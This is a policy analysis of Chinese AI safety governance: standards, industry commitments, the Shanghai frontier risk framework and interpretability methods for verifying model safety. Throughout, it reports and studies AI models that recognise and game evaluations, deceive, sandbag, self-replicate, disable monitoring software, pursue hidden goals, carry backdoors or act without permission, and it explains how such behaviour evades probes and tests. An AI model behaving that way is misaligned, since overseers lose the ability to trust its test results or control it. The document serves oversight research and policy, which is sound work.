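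A bank could devise a reasonable measure of how well its loan decisions are explained, even if a large language model made the decisions. It could take 200 refused applications and ask the model for the main reason for each refusal. It would then correct only that factor, for example by removing a missed payment, and run the application again. If the decision changed in 150 cases, the explanations would score 75%. The bank would have to repeat each run several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

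Such a score would help refused applicants, but it would have flaws. An applicant with both a low income and a missed payment might be refused again after the bank removed the missed payment, even if the model had truthfully named it as the main reason. The score would also not meet the Framework's stricter aim of reflecting the actual process, because no test that only reruns the application can do so.

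Measuring how well an explanation describes a model's internals is harder. Researchers who think certain parts of a network produce a behaviour can disable everything else and measure how much of the behaviour remains. This can score an explanation of one known behaviour, but not of the whole model. A regulator worried about hidden tendencies would want to know about the behaviours that nobody has thought to study.

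CAICT is also doubtful about measurement in models with hundreds of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In its January 2026 report, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* ("AI Safety Governance Research Report"), it writes that people can hardly quantify how much each parameter influences such a model's output. If so, a company could score the explanations that a large model offers, but not yet how well anyone understands the model.

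### How CAICT uses the word

CAICT's reports are non-binding advice to industry. But the institute also helps write industry standards and runs a large safety benchmark, so its interpretation of explainability is likely to influence what companies test.

In the December 2024 report, CAICT treats opacity mostly as a problem of accountability. It argues that even experts struggle to explain how a deep learning algorithm reaches a result, so responsibility is hard to establish when AI causes harm. CAICT also advises companies to identify risks by using visualisation tools and explainability algorithms to analyse a model's "decision logic" (决策逻辑). Elsewhere in the report, it advises them to consider postponing or cancelling deployment if a high-priority risk would be serious and they can't reduce it soon. Together these steps could amount to safety verification, in which a company examines a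 model before deciding whether to release it, but CAICT doesn't connect them.

By January 2026, CAICT was criticizing opacity more broadly, saying that it makes problems hard to trace, deprives safety protection (安全防护) of an effective basis, and leaves users unable to judge whether an output is reliable. The points about tracing and user trust fit the accountability sense fairly well, while the point about protection is closer to safety verification.

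The report's most concrete example is a system for directing work in a coal mine. The system must give its confidence in each output and explain the key features behind it, and a built-in library of safety rules then checks the instruction. CAICT calls this a double check of "explainable AI + expert rules". As with the doctor and the chest scan, people receive the explanation before they act on the output. The rules also provide some protection if the explanation is wrong, because they can reject a dangerous instruction regardless of the explanation.

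CAICT expects explainability to become a priority in medicine, finance, justice and self-driving vehicles. It wants providers to develop visual reports that show users the key features behind a decision and the weight of each. Such a report would suit a loan model with 20 inputs, but it would be less informative for a chatbot responding to a long conversation, where the features might be thousands of words that mean little individually.

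CAICT does discuss models that behave differently under test. It cites research in which reasoning models deliberately behaved more safely in evaluations than in real settings, and it recommends three ways to test for deception:

- Developers can confuse a model about whether it is in training, evaluation or real use, so that it can't adapt its behaviour to the situation.
- They can use a "lie detector" (测谎仪), which in CAICT's description means disguising a test as a routine task to reveal hidden abilities.
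- They can use "chain-of-thought inspection and parameter analysis" (思维链透视与参数解析), where the chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers.

The last name is the clearest reference to model internals in either report. But the method CAICT then describes combines chain-of-thought monitoring with output monitoring, and does not involve analysing parameters. CAICT calls the chain of thought "internal" (内部), although it is text that the model produces. The named examples of all three methods come from Western companies and research groups such as Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI.

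CAICT's benchmark tests models' behaviour and is far larger than the question banks in the national standard. It has more than a million test items, uses over 20 attack methods, and covers more than 30 types of safety problem. The 2025 version added a category for frontier risks, which come from the most advanced models. A benchmark this large can find many faults that 2,000 questions would miss, but a model that recognised the test could still pass it.

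## What Chinese companies promised in their safety commitments

Chinese standards let companies decide whether to study their models' internals. Companies have made voluntary safety commitments, first alongside Western developers in May 2024 and then through a Chinese industry alliance that December. In all these commitments, transparency means publishing a model's capabilities, limits and risks, and how the company manages those risks. No company promised to explain individual outputs or study a model's internals, and the word 可解释性 (explainability) doesn't appear in the Chinese text of the latest version of the commitments.

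### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models. Zhipu.ai, now also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among them. The organisers had approached other Chinese companies, according to *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025), an article for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

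More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). At least one of them was probably Chinese, because *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) refers to Chinese signatories in the plural. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not signed by late 2025, according to *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

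AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archived copy of the text, lists eight commitments. Companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development and use (I), and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable (II). They would describe how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds (III) and what they would do if a model reached one (IV). They would also keep improving these methods (V), assign responsibility for them inside the company (VI), report publicly on how they carried out these commitments (VII), and explain how outsiders were involved (VIII). Each company also promised to publish a safety framework setting all this out by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

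Judged by the four questions, commitments I to IV come fairly close to safety verification. The company gathers evidence about the whole model before deployment, and that evidence goes to the developer and sometimes to outside evaluators or governments. The decision to develop or deploy a model also depends on the result, because companies promised to do neither if they could not keep the model's risks below the thresholds.

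The commitments don't specify what kind of evidence a company needs, so a company could rely entirely on behavioural tests. In the phrase "internal and external evaluations", "internal" means that the company's own staff carry out the evaluations, not that anyone examines the model's internals.

The thresholds still give a company a reason to investigate further. If the maker of the coding model had set a threshold for deliberately inserting weaknesses into software, good results in tests the model could recognise would not show that the model was below it.

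The words "explain" and "explanation" each appear once in the commitments, both times about the company's procedures. Companies should explain how they chose their thresholds and how, "if at all", governments, academics and others take part in assessing risk. These explanations would help outsiders judge a company's risk management, but they would not cover a model's individual decisions, such as why it rejected a loan application.

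### Seventeen companies sign in China

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA) issued its AI Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺) in December 2024. CAICT, the alliance's secretariat, announced them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees CAICT and guides the alliance, so Singer sees implicit government backing for the commitments, though they are formally industry self-regulation.

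The first 17 signatories were Alibaba, Baidu, Volcano Engine (ByteDance's cloud business), Megvii, 01.AI, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Fourth Paradigm, Huawei, iFlytek, Ant Group, 360, SenseTime, MiniMax, Tencent, China Telecom's AI company, and China Mobile. AGORA's English copy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", apparently a literal translation of its Chinese name.

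There were six commitments in 2024, and a seventh followed in 2025. The table applies the four questions to each.

| Commitment | Who receives the information? | What does it cover? | When? | Which decision depends on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I. Safety teams and risk management | The company's own staff | Risks, measured against baselines that the company sets | Throughout development and deployment | How to reduce the risk |
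| II. Safety testing | By implication, the company's own staff | A model's behaviour, including its reasoning and its performance in fields such as health and law | Before release or an update | Not stated |
| III. Data security | The company's own staff | Tampering with training data, and access to business and user data | Not stated | How to deal with tampered data |
| IV. Infrastructure security | The company's own staff | Weaknesses in software and hardware | Regularly | How to respond and improve |
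| V. Model transparency | The public and other stakeholders | Abilities, limits, fields of use, risks and safety practices | Not stated | Not stated, but presumably whether and how to use the model |
| VI. Frontier safety research | The public | Research findings | Not stated | Not stated |
| VII. International cooperation (2025 only) | Foreign counterparts | Experience in identifying and controlling risks | Not stated | Not stated |

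In Commitment II, companies promise to red-team a model (attack it as a hostile user might) before they release it, which is the right time for safety verification. But no result would oblige a company to delay the release. The commitment lists "understanding" among the model abilities that companies should test, but includes nothing about how well people understand the model.

Under Commitment III, companies promise to detect data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, for instance to plant a backdoor. Finding the corrupted data in time would prevent the backdoor, but the commitments don't specifically require companies to search the finished model for backdoors they missed.

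The 2024 version of Commitment VI offered the best opening for research on model internals. Companies promised to assess risks in new applications such as AI agents and robots, including "potential biases, discrimination, or uncontrollable elements". A company worried about uncontrollable elements in an agent might well examine its activations, but it could also observe the agent's behavior instead.

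### The 2025 version

CAICT and three partners, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, released an expanded version of the commitments, 中国人工智能安全承诺框架, on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The official English title, *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework*, uses both "security" and "safety" for 安全.

The new version came out under the name of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of research institutions that started at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its emergence "a pivotal moment for China's frontier AI governance". In October 2025, however, Elmgren and colleagues reported that it still had no dedicated staff or budget.

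Commitment V is headed 增强模型透明度 ("enhance model transparency"). Its central promise is to "公开披露模型的功能、适用领域以及局限性" (publicly disclose the model's functions, fields of use and limitations). The English version issued with it is looser in that companies would "provide clear information", which need not be public. It is stronger in that it uses "capabilities" for 功能, a word closer to "functions" or "features". A list of product features could satisfy the Chinese wording, but an English-speaking safety researcher might expect test results on what the model can do, including anything dangerous.

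Companies also promise to disclose their "安全治理实践举措" (safety governance practices) and to tell the public about possible risks through "模型说明、服务协议等方式" (model descriptions, service agreements and other means). Companies write these documents for their customers. A model description could include research on activations, but a service agreement is unlikely to.

The heading of Commitment VI is "积极开展前沿安全研究,防范前沿领域安全风险" (actively carry out frontier safety research and guard against safety risks in frontier fields). When CAICT introduced the framework, it described this addition as preventing the risks of frontier AI (前沿人工智能). But in the commitment itself, 前沿 ("frontier") describes the fields where people use AI, not the most capable models.

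The 2025 version also drops the 2024 English text's mentions of uncontrollable elements and bias. Companies now promise instead to assess the risk of misuse (滥用风险) in frontier fields and to prevent misuse in high-risk settings. A company can often test for misuse by asking the model for dangerous help and seeing whether it refuses. Hidden tendencies are a different problem, because a model might have them even when every user means well. TC260 moved in the opposite direction two months later, giving loss of control more space in Framework 2.0.

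Elmgren and colleagues describe the 2025 version as a second round of commitments and note that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader's comment under their article calls this description highly misleading. The commenter says the new text was a plan for later work that no company had yet signed, and that DeepSeek and others had just disclosed how they had carried out the 2024 promises. An anonymous comment is weak evidence, but the new text is written on behalf of "members" of CnAISDA and lists no companies. DeepSeek's absence therefore doesn't reliably show that the company had withdrawn.

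### The Chinese and Seoul texts compared

| Point | Seoul, May 2024 | AIIA, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities and limits | Publicly report them, with appropriate and inappropriate uses | Give clear information on them, with fields of use |
| Safety practices | Report publicly on how the company carries out its commitments, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | Proactively disclose governance measures |
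| Information for governments | Share details that can't be public, as appropriate | No specific promise |
| Limits on risk | Set thresholds, explain the choice and give examples | Set "realistic" baselines, with no promise to explain them |
| Outside scrutiny | Explain how outsiders take part in assessing risk | Accept oversight by all stakeholders, without details |
| Release | Do not deploy if risks can't be kept below the thresholds | Red-team first, with no result that prevents release |
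| Reasons for individual outputs | No promise | No promise |
| Study of model internals | No promise | No promise |

Singer concludes that the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese one, because the two are very similar and share some identical phrases. He sees this as part of a pattern in which China launches a domestic version of an idea shortly before joining an international effort. His example is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which came out two weeks before China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a November 2023 international statement on AI risk.

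Singer also describes how the Chinese commitments differ from the Seoul commitments. The Chinese companies promised more on data and infrastructure security, and they included appropriate safety measures for open-source models, an area where Chinese developers are especially strong. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines for severe risks, which the Chinese text lacks. He suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it welcomed AI.

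The transparency commitments in the two texts are now nearly the same, and both mostly cover how companies describe their products to the public. The missing red lines matter more for safety verification. A company that must stop at a threshold needs evidence of whether its model has crossed it, and behavioural tests may not provide enough. If the company has promised only to test and describe its model, it has much less need to know why the model passed.

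### What the companies have published

Elmgren and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that no Chinese signatory had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, and that compliance was patchy worldwide. The clearest test is whether each signatory published the safety framework it had promised. The Future of Life Institute's records on Z.ai conflict. Its sheet on the Seoul signatories describes a published framework that the company was still implementing, but in another sheet the institute says it could find no public framework for Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, also says that none of the three has one.

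Z.ai has a written policy for cases where safety tests show that a model exceeds its "unacceptable-risk" threshold. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company must promptly tell the competent regulator, and only the regulator. The policy implies that Z.ai has set a threshold of the kind the Seoul text calls for, though outsiders can't judge whether the threshold is sensible. The company reported having 20 to 30 technical staff on its safety teams.

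The 2026 index gives Alibaba some credit for disclosing its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour more openly than its peers. Reviewers also thought it had properly addressed an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Such disclosure is useful for safety, but a company can measure this tendency without interpreting the model's internals, by counting how often the model misbehaves in tests.

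No Chinese signatory appears to have published an examination of a model's internals to justify releasing it. The Future of Life Institute credits none of the three companies with one. This doesn't rule out such work, because a company might examine activations privately or mention the work in a technical paper without connecting it to a release. A public version could look like Anthropic's system cards, which report experiments on activations alongside the other safety evidence for a new model.

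### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index grades nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model cards, research papers, benchmarks, news reports and a survey, which Z.ai answered but Alibaba and DeepSeek did not. Seven outside experts graded the areas they knew best, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades for each area and then averaged the areas, on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and an F 0. The table includes Anthropic, which had the highest overall grade, for comparison.

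| | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | D- (0.88) | D- (0.87) | F (0.47) | C+ (2.66) |
| Risk assessment | F | F | F | C+ |
| Current harms | C- | C- | D- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D- | D- | F | B- |
| Existential safety | F | F | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | D- | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | D | D- | B+ |

Z.ai and DeepSeek had received a D in the previous edition, while Alibaba's grade did not change. The US company xAI and the French company Mistral also failed, and both scored below Z.ai and Alibaba.

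All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside review before release. They got their best grades on current harms, a category that depends heavily on benchmarks of models' outputs, though DeepSeek's grade there was only a D-.

The grades provide little direct information about explainability. None of the 37 indicators is specifically about examining a model's internals before release, so a company could earn a better grade without looking inside its models. Interpretability appears under existential safety, where no company scored above a D+, as one example of the safety research that companies might publish. One reviewer was sceptical of relying on interpretability at all, arguing that "detection is not prevention" and that a focus on internals ignores the setting in which people use a model.

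The method may also undercount what Chinese companies do. The institute relies mainly on public information and admits that it struggles to tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A Chinese company that gives its test results to the CAC but doesn't publish them would look much like one that ran no tests. The institute tries to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. One reviewer, Zeng Yi, works in Beijing and helps lead CnAISDA. Even so, the index concludes that the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflect China's regulatory environment rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. It describes complete deference to government guidance as "complete passivity" in the face of extreme risks.

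### Whether unenforced promises show anything

A sceptic could reasonably dismiss all of these texts, because nobody penalises a company for breaking them and the Chinese signatories of the Seoul text had not kept their promises more than a year after signing. The Future of Life Institute reports that four Western companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, have also weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approached red lines. One of the institute's reviewers called the relevant commitments by companies without frameworks "generic and used only as a reference".

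Nobody would enforce the promises, which is a good reason not to treat them as evidence of how companies behave. Their wording can still show what kind of evidence the drafters expected companies to give. Without enforcement, a promise to improve explainability would have placed almost no burden on the companies, and official Chinese principles had included one since 2019. The drafters instead chose red-team tests, model descriptions and service agreements. Companies already produce much of this material for customers and regulators, so it was probably what came to mind when the drafters considered how to show that a model was safe.

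But the omission doesn't show a distinctively Chinese view. The Seoul text also omits model internals, and if the Chinese text was modeled on it, the omission may have carried over. Anthropic also signed the Seoul text and later published work on its models' internals that the text didn't specifically require, and a Chinese company could do the same.

The wording of the commitments may matter more in China if it later becomes law. Singer notes that working groups of the same alliance, led by CAICT officials, produced recommendations and a joint pledge in 2019 and 2020 that became a foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), which US companies agreed to, were likewise meant to last until regulations covered substantially the same issues. If Chinese regulators turned the current commitments into rules without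 adding to them, companies would have to red-team their models and publish their limits and risks, but could still release a model without examining its internals.

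## The Shanghai frontier risk framework and research on model internals

The safety commitments of China's AI industry alliance contain no red lines. The state-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory proposed some in July 2025, at the Shanghai conference where CAICT released the revised commitments. They appear in its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (here, the Shanghai framework), which it wrote with Concordia AI. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the conference calls it China's first comprehensive framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models, though Concordia was describing its own work.

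The Shanghai framework is a voluntary guideline for developers. It fits the safety-verification sense better than the state documents do, because it concerns whole models and a bad result can stop a release. But its release rules don't require anyone to examine a model's internals, and the laboratory's own tests seem to have relied on the models' behaviour.

### From a risk to a zone

The framework's six parts are risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. For identification, the laboratory's page on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* sorts risks into four domains by the source of the threat. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

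| Domain | Source of the threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Malicious outsiders | A criminal uses a model to break into a network |
| Loss of control | The model's own tendency to undermine control | A model disables the software that monitors it |
| Accident | Human error or a model's misjudgement | A model misreads a sensor in a power station |
| Systemic | A mismatch between the technology and institutions | Many agents commit fraud together, faster than banks can respond |

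In 2024, TC260 classified loss of control as an ethical risk of AI applications. The Shanghai framework attributes it to a tendency of the model itself, so the model is the obvious thing to examine. The framework distinguishes passive loss of control, in which human oversight gradually weakens, from active loss of control, in which AI systems work against that oversight, and focuses on the latter.

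The developer then analyses each threat by its deployment environment, its source and the capability that makes it possible. For the model that occasionally inserts a weakness into the software it writes, the environment is the customers' software. The source is the model's own tendency if nobody planted the behaviour, and the capability is skill at writing flaws that reviewers miss. The danger shrinks if any of these changes. For example, a model with the same tendency would do little harm if its code never left a sandbox.

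This analysis helps the developer set red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes, and yellow lines, which mark concrete scenarios that could lead to them. For the coding model, the red line might be an attack that uses a flaw the model inserted in code to shut down a power network. The yellow line might be a trial in which the model inserts exploitable flaws that experienced reviewers miss. The developer can run that trial safely, but it would have to prevent the attack without ever observing one.

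*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the laboratory's companion report, sets out what follows from the results:

- **Green zone:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow zone:** the developer should strengthen its mitigations and control who can use the model and how.
- **Red zone:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has adequately reduced the risk.

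None of the explainability clauses in TC260's first Framework has a consequence like that of the Shanghai framework's red zone. However, the red zone applies only to developers that choose to follow the Shanghai framework.

### The role left for interpretability

The zone definitions don't make interpretability a condition for release. They refer to outcomes, threat scenarios and how manageable the risk is, and the laboratory's page lists red-teaming, benchmarks and quantitative metrics as its evidence. A developer could still choose interpretability as one of several methods, either using activations to help decide whether a model has crossed a yellow line or monitoring them during deployment as one of the stronger mitigations in the yellow zone.

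The framework nevertheless gives developers a good reason to choose research on model internals. It recommends risk models that let developers update the probability of harm as evidence arrives, and gives a failed red-teaming attempt as an example of such evidence. A failed attempt is more reassuring the more likely it was to succeed against a dangerous model.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its coding model has a hidden tendency to insert weaknesses. If the tests would expose that tendency 80% of the time, and a harmless model always passes, a clean result lowers the probability to about 2%. If the model recognises most tests, and they would therefore expose the tendency only 20% of the time, a clean result lowers it only to about 8%. Evidence from the model's activations could help the developer tell which case applies.

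### Eighteen models, seven areas

The companion report covers 18 models that were available by 10 July 2025. Thirteen have open weights, including models from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Meta and Mistral. The other five are proprietary models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The laboratory included both standard and reasoning models to see whether stronger reasoning is associated with particular risks.

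It first measured general ability on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as coding, mathematics and agentic tasks. It then tested for frontier risks in seven areas.

| Area | What the tests concern | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Breaking into servers and turning weaknesses into working attacks | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Biology and chemistry | Dangerous knowledge, and help with laboratory problems | The laboratory couldn't rule out yellow for most models |
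| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models | Most models in yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Dishonesty under pressure, and deliberately poor performance in evaluations | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Secretly pursuing a different goal during AI development | No model crossed the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Installing a working copy on other machines without supervision | Most in green, some reasoning models in yellow |
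| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No zone, because the risk doesn't depend on one model's capability alone |

No model crossed a red line. Newer models did tend to have worse safety scores on cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

A green result can reflect a lack of capability or restraint. On GAIA, a benchmark of practical tasks for AI assistants, the smallest Llama model scored 4.9 and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 61.2. If the small Llama model fails to copy itself to another machine, the most likely reason is that it can't, so the failure is little evidence of what a more capable model with the same tendencies would do. The same failure by o4-mini would be somewhat better evidence of restraint, unless the model recognised the test.

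Some of the laboratory's definitions refer to a model's internals. It defines dishonesty as making "statements that contradict their own internal beliefs". For uncontrolled AI research, it describes models that look aligned but "secretly optimize for a different objective, their inner mesa-objective". (A mesa-objective is a goal a model acquires in training, which may differ from the one its developers intended.) Behaviour can provide indirect evidence of both. To test for dishonesty, a tester can ask a question in a neutral setting, ask it again when the model has a reason to lie, and compare the answers. This is a sensible test, but it assumes that the neutral answer reveals what the model believes.

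A hidden goal is harder to test for in this way, because a model that pursued one only when it expected no scrutiny would behave well for most testers. The finding that no model crossed the yellow line for uncontrolled AI research is therefore more reassuring about how the models behaved in those tests than about whether they have the mesa-objective described in the definition.

The report's overview describes the experiments in terms of the models' outputs and actions, and mentions no results from activations. The results for the five proprietary models almost certainly rest on behaviour, because outside researchers can't normally obtain those models' activations. The laboratory had the weights of the other 13 and could have examined their internals, but it placed all the models in the same zones, which suggests that it judged them all by behaviour.

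### The 2026 update

The laboratory issued version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* in February 2026. It covers cyber offence, persuasion, strategic deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. The cyber scenarios are more complex than before, and the persuasion tests include newly released models trying to persuade other models. The laboratory also proposes mitigations and reports that it has validated them.

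The work on uncontrolled AI research now concentrates on "mis-evolution", in which agents go wrong as they add to their own memory and tools. Pre-release checks alone can miss this. An agent may start with harmless notes, then save a bad shortcut from one task and apply it to the next hundred. Its weights would be unchanged, so a report on the model that was correct at release would not cover the new behavior. An evaluator would also have to examine the agent's memory and tools, and repeat the examination during use.

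State documents now also cover AI agents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports that TC260's Framework 3.0 includes a dedicated framework for managing their risks. Its three classes of risk are endogenous (inherent), application and derivative, broadly the same arrangement TC260 used in 2025.

The Shanghai laboratory also offers two tools, DeepSafe and DeepScan, under the heading "from evaluation to diagnosis". DeepSafe tests models with more than 25 datasets, and DeepScan is meant to diagnose them. The laboratory's page describes only a workflow of registering, configuring, executing and summarising. It does not specify what DeepScan inspects, so it is unclear whether the tool examines activations, as a diagnostic tool might.

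The finding that no model had crossed a red line dates from July 2025 and may not hold for today's models. In May 2026 Concordia AI said of its own monitoring results that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia's indices are separate from the laboratory's zones, so this doesn't mean those models belong in the red zone.

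### The 45-degree line

The red and yellow lines come from a broader idea, the "45-degree law," which Zhou Bowen, the Shanghai laboratory's director, presented at the 2024 conference. He proposed that safety should advance in proportion to capability. The name refers to a graph of safety against capability, on which equal progress in both follows a 45-degree line.

*Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), a position paper from the laboratory and Tsinghua University, develops this into a roadmap for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. It proposes five levels of trustworthiness: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. It also arranges safety research in a hierarchy inspired by computer scientist Judea Pearl's "ladder of causation". The ladder's three rungs are observing that two things go together, changing one to see what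 happens to the other, and working out what would have happened if things had been different.

This structure is promising for research on internals, because much of that research involves changing something inside a network and observing the result. But the laboratory's plans also rely on models monitoring themselves. Zhou told the 2025 conference that systems able to outperform 99% of human experts in many fields should have "evolutionary reflective capabilities". One of the laboratory's projects, SafeWork-R1, trains a reasoning model to reason about safety and reflect on its own conduct. This may well make the model safer, but it doesn't verify that the model is safe, since a model with a hidden tendency could also produce convincing reflections.

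SafeWork-V1 applies a different kind of verification, called formal verification, to code that AI agents produce. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. This could be very useful against the coding model. If the specification ruled out the weakness, the code would fail the check whether the model had made a mistake, carried a backdoor or recognised its earlier tests. The check would not show which of these had happened, and it would offer little protection against flaws that the specification didn't cover.

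### Whether verification belongs to the laboratories

Chinese researchers pay much more attention to hidden tendencies in AI than Chinese standards do. China's first national standards on AI security focus on current harms rather than frontier risks, according to *AI Safety in China #21*, an issue of Concordia's newsletter that also mentions Chinese technical papers on AI deception. By April 2026, Chinese researchers were documenting agents that disguised misaligned actions as legitimate behaviour, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

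These papers have a clear safety purpose, but researchers can do such work by watching what agents do, without examining their internals. The best evidence that Chinese laboratories practise safety verification would be a steady body of work that examines internals to decide whether a model is safe to use. Concordia's published totals don't show that such a body of work exists. Its report *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers on frontier safety a month over six months and identified 11 research groups behind a substantial share of them. It highlights unlearning, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking and self-awareness as growing topics, but not interpretability.

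The laboratory's ideas also reach state officials. In 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, singled out the 45-degree law as a leading domestic example of thinking on frontier safety. The CAC's website also carried the commentary on Framework 2.0 by Wang Yingchun, one of the laboratory's researchers, as China Daily reported. However, the standards on generative AI do not yet include anything like the laboratory's red zone.

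Some support for interpretability research comes from official settings. The Global AI Governance Action Plan, issued at the 2025 conference, calls for more investment in research on interpretability, transparency and safety. Concordia AI points out that the plan came from the conference rather than directly from the central government, and that nobody has named a body to carry it out. At the same event, Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that rushed deployment would probably weaken both explainability and human oversight. This single speech linked explainability to control more directly than most official texts do.

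The laboratories have supplied much of what the state documents lack, including a definition of the dangerous tendency, a time to look for it and a consequence if it is found. But neither the Shanghai framework nor its test reports show that the laboratories also use model internals in the decision.

### What researchers can learn from activations

State documents may leave out model internals because the available methods can't yet support a strict rule. These methods vary a good deal in what they can establish.

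The simplest method is a probe. Researchers write a network's activations at one position in a text as a vector *h*. The probe multiplies each number in *h* by a weight from a vector *w*, then adds the results and a constant *b* to give a score, *w·h + b*. Researchers train *w* and *b* on labelled examples, such as honest and dishonest answers. A high score on a new answer then counts as a sign of dishonesty.

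A probe needs so little compute that it can run while a model is in use, but it shows only that the activations contain certain information, which the model may not be using. The probe might also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied dishonesty in the examples, such as a nervous tone. And it needs examples to learn from, which don't exist for a tendency that hasn't been discovered. Researchers can train it on models that they instructed to lie, but unprompted deception may look different in the activations.

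When faults are rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if the probe is fairly accurate. If the coding model inserted a weakness in one of every 10,000 programs, 100 out of a million programs would contain one. A probe that caught 95% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of sound programs would flag 95 programs with a weakness and 9,999 sound ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. The probe would still be useful, since reviewers could concentrate on about 10,000 programs instead of a million. But an automatic circuit breaker connected to it would constantly stop the service because of false alarms.

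A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns, without labelled examples, to rebuild *h* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary: *h ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + …*, where nearly all the *a*'s are zero for any one piece of text. Researchers read the passages in which a direction is most active and name it, for example, "insecure code". They may find concepts they hadn't thought to look for. However, the sum doesn't reproduce *h* exactly, and the part it misses could matter. The names are also interpretations, and a direction that looks like "insecure code" in 50 passages may mean something broader in others.

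Both methods find associations, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder of causation. To learn what a direction does, researchers have to intervene. In activation steering, they replace *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the direction *v*. They can also disable a component, or copy its activations from one run of the model to another. If the behaviour changes as predicted, and random changes of the same size don't have that effect, they have reasonable evidence that the direction helps cause the behaviour.

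Even then, the evidence covers only the inputs tested. A strong intervention can put a network into a state it would never reach in normal use. A network may also have several routes to the same behaviour, so disabling one may change little even though that route normally matters.

### Nobody can certify an absence

No current method can establish that a model has no dangerous tendency, which is what a regulator would most like to know. If researchers search for one and find nothing, they may have searched for the wrong thing. CAICT's doubts about measuring the influence of individual parameters apply to large models in general, but the difficulty is greatest when trying to rule out a dangerous tendency.

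Developers can at least measure how good a search is by planting known backdoors in copies of a model and asking a separate team, which doesn't know what they planted, to find them. If the team finds all 20 backdoors, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the 95% confidence level. This estimate applies only to flaws that resemble the planted ones. A tendency that arose during training might be much harder to find than a backdoor that an engineer inserted.

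Relying on one method is also risky. A developer might retrain a model until a probe stops flagging it. The training could remove the dangerous tendency, or it could just change how the network represents that tendency, so that the probe no longer detects it. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and using them only to evaluate the finished model.

### What a stricter requirement could ask for

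Requiring specified checks would be more realistic than requiring developers to prove a model safe from its internals, which would be impracticable and would probably lead companies to produce documents that only looked like proof. A rule could require developers of the most capable models to measure how suppressing a model's recognition of tests changes its behaviour. It could also require them to search for backdoors using a method they had tried on planted ones, report how many of the planted ones it missed, and state in advance what result would delay a release. Anthropic has already done the first of these checks for several models, so at least one large developer can do it before a release.

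Such a rule could be added to any of three existing documents. The national standard on generative AI already requires providers to inspect models for backdoors, and TC260 could add a minimum detection rate. TC260's 2026 draft guidelines would have companies test explainability before deploying certain systems, and could specify that the test include model internals for some of them. The Shanghai framework could treat a missing or inconclusive check as a reason to keep a model in the yellow zone, where deployment is controlled.

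The main difficulty would be finding the expertise. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model is unlikely to have staff who can interpret activations, so the duty would make more sense for the developer of the underlying model. If the weights were open, universities and state laboratories could repeat the developer's checks.

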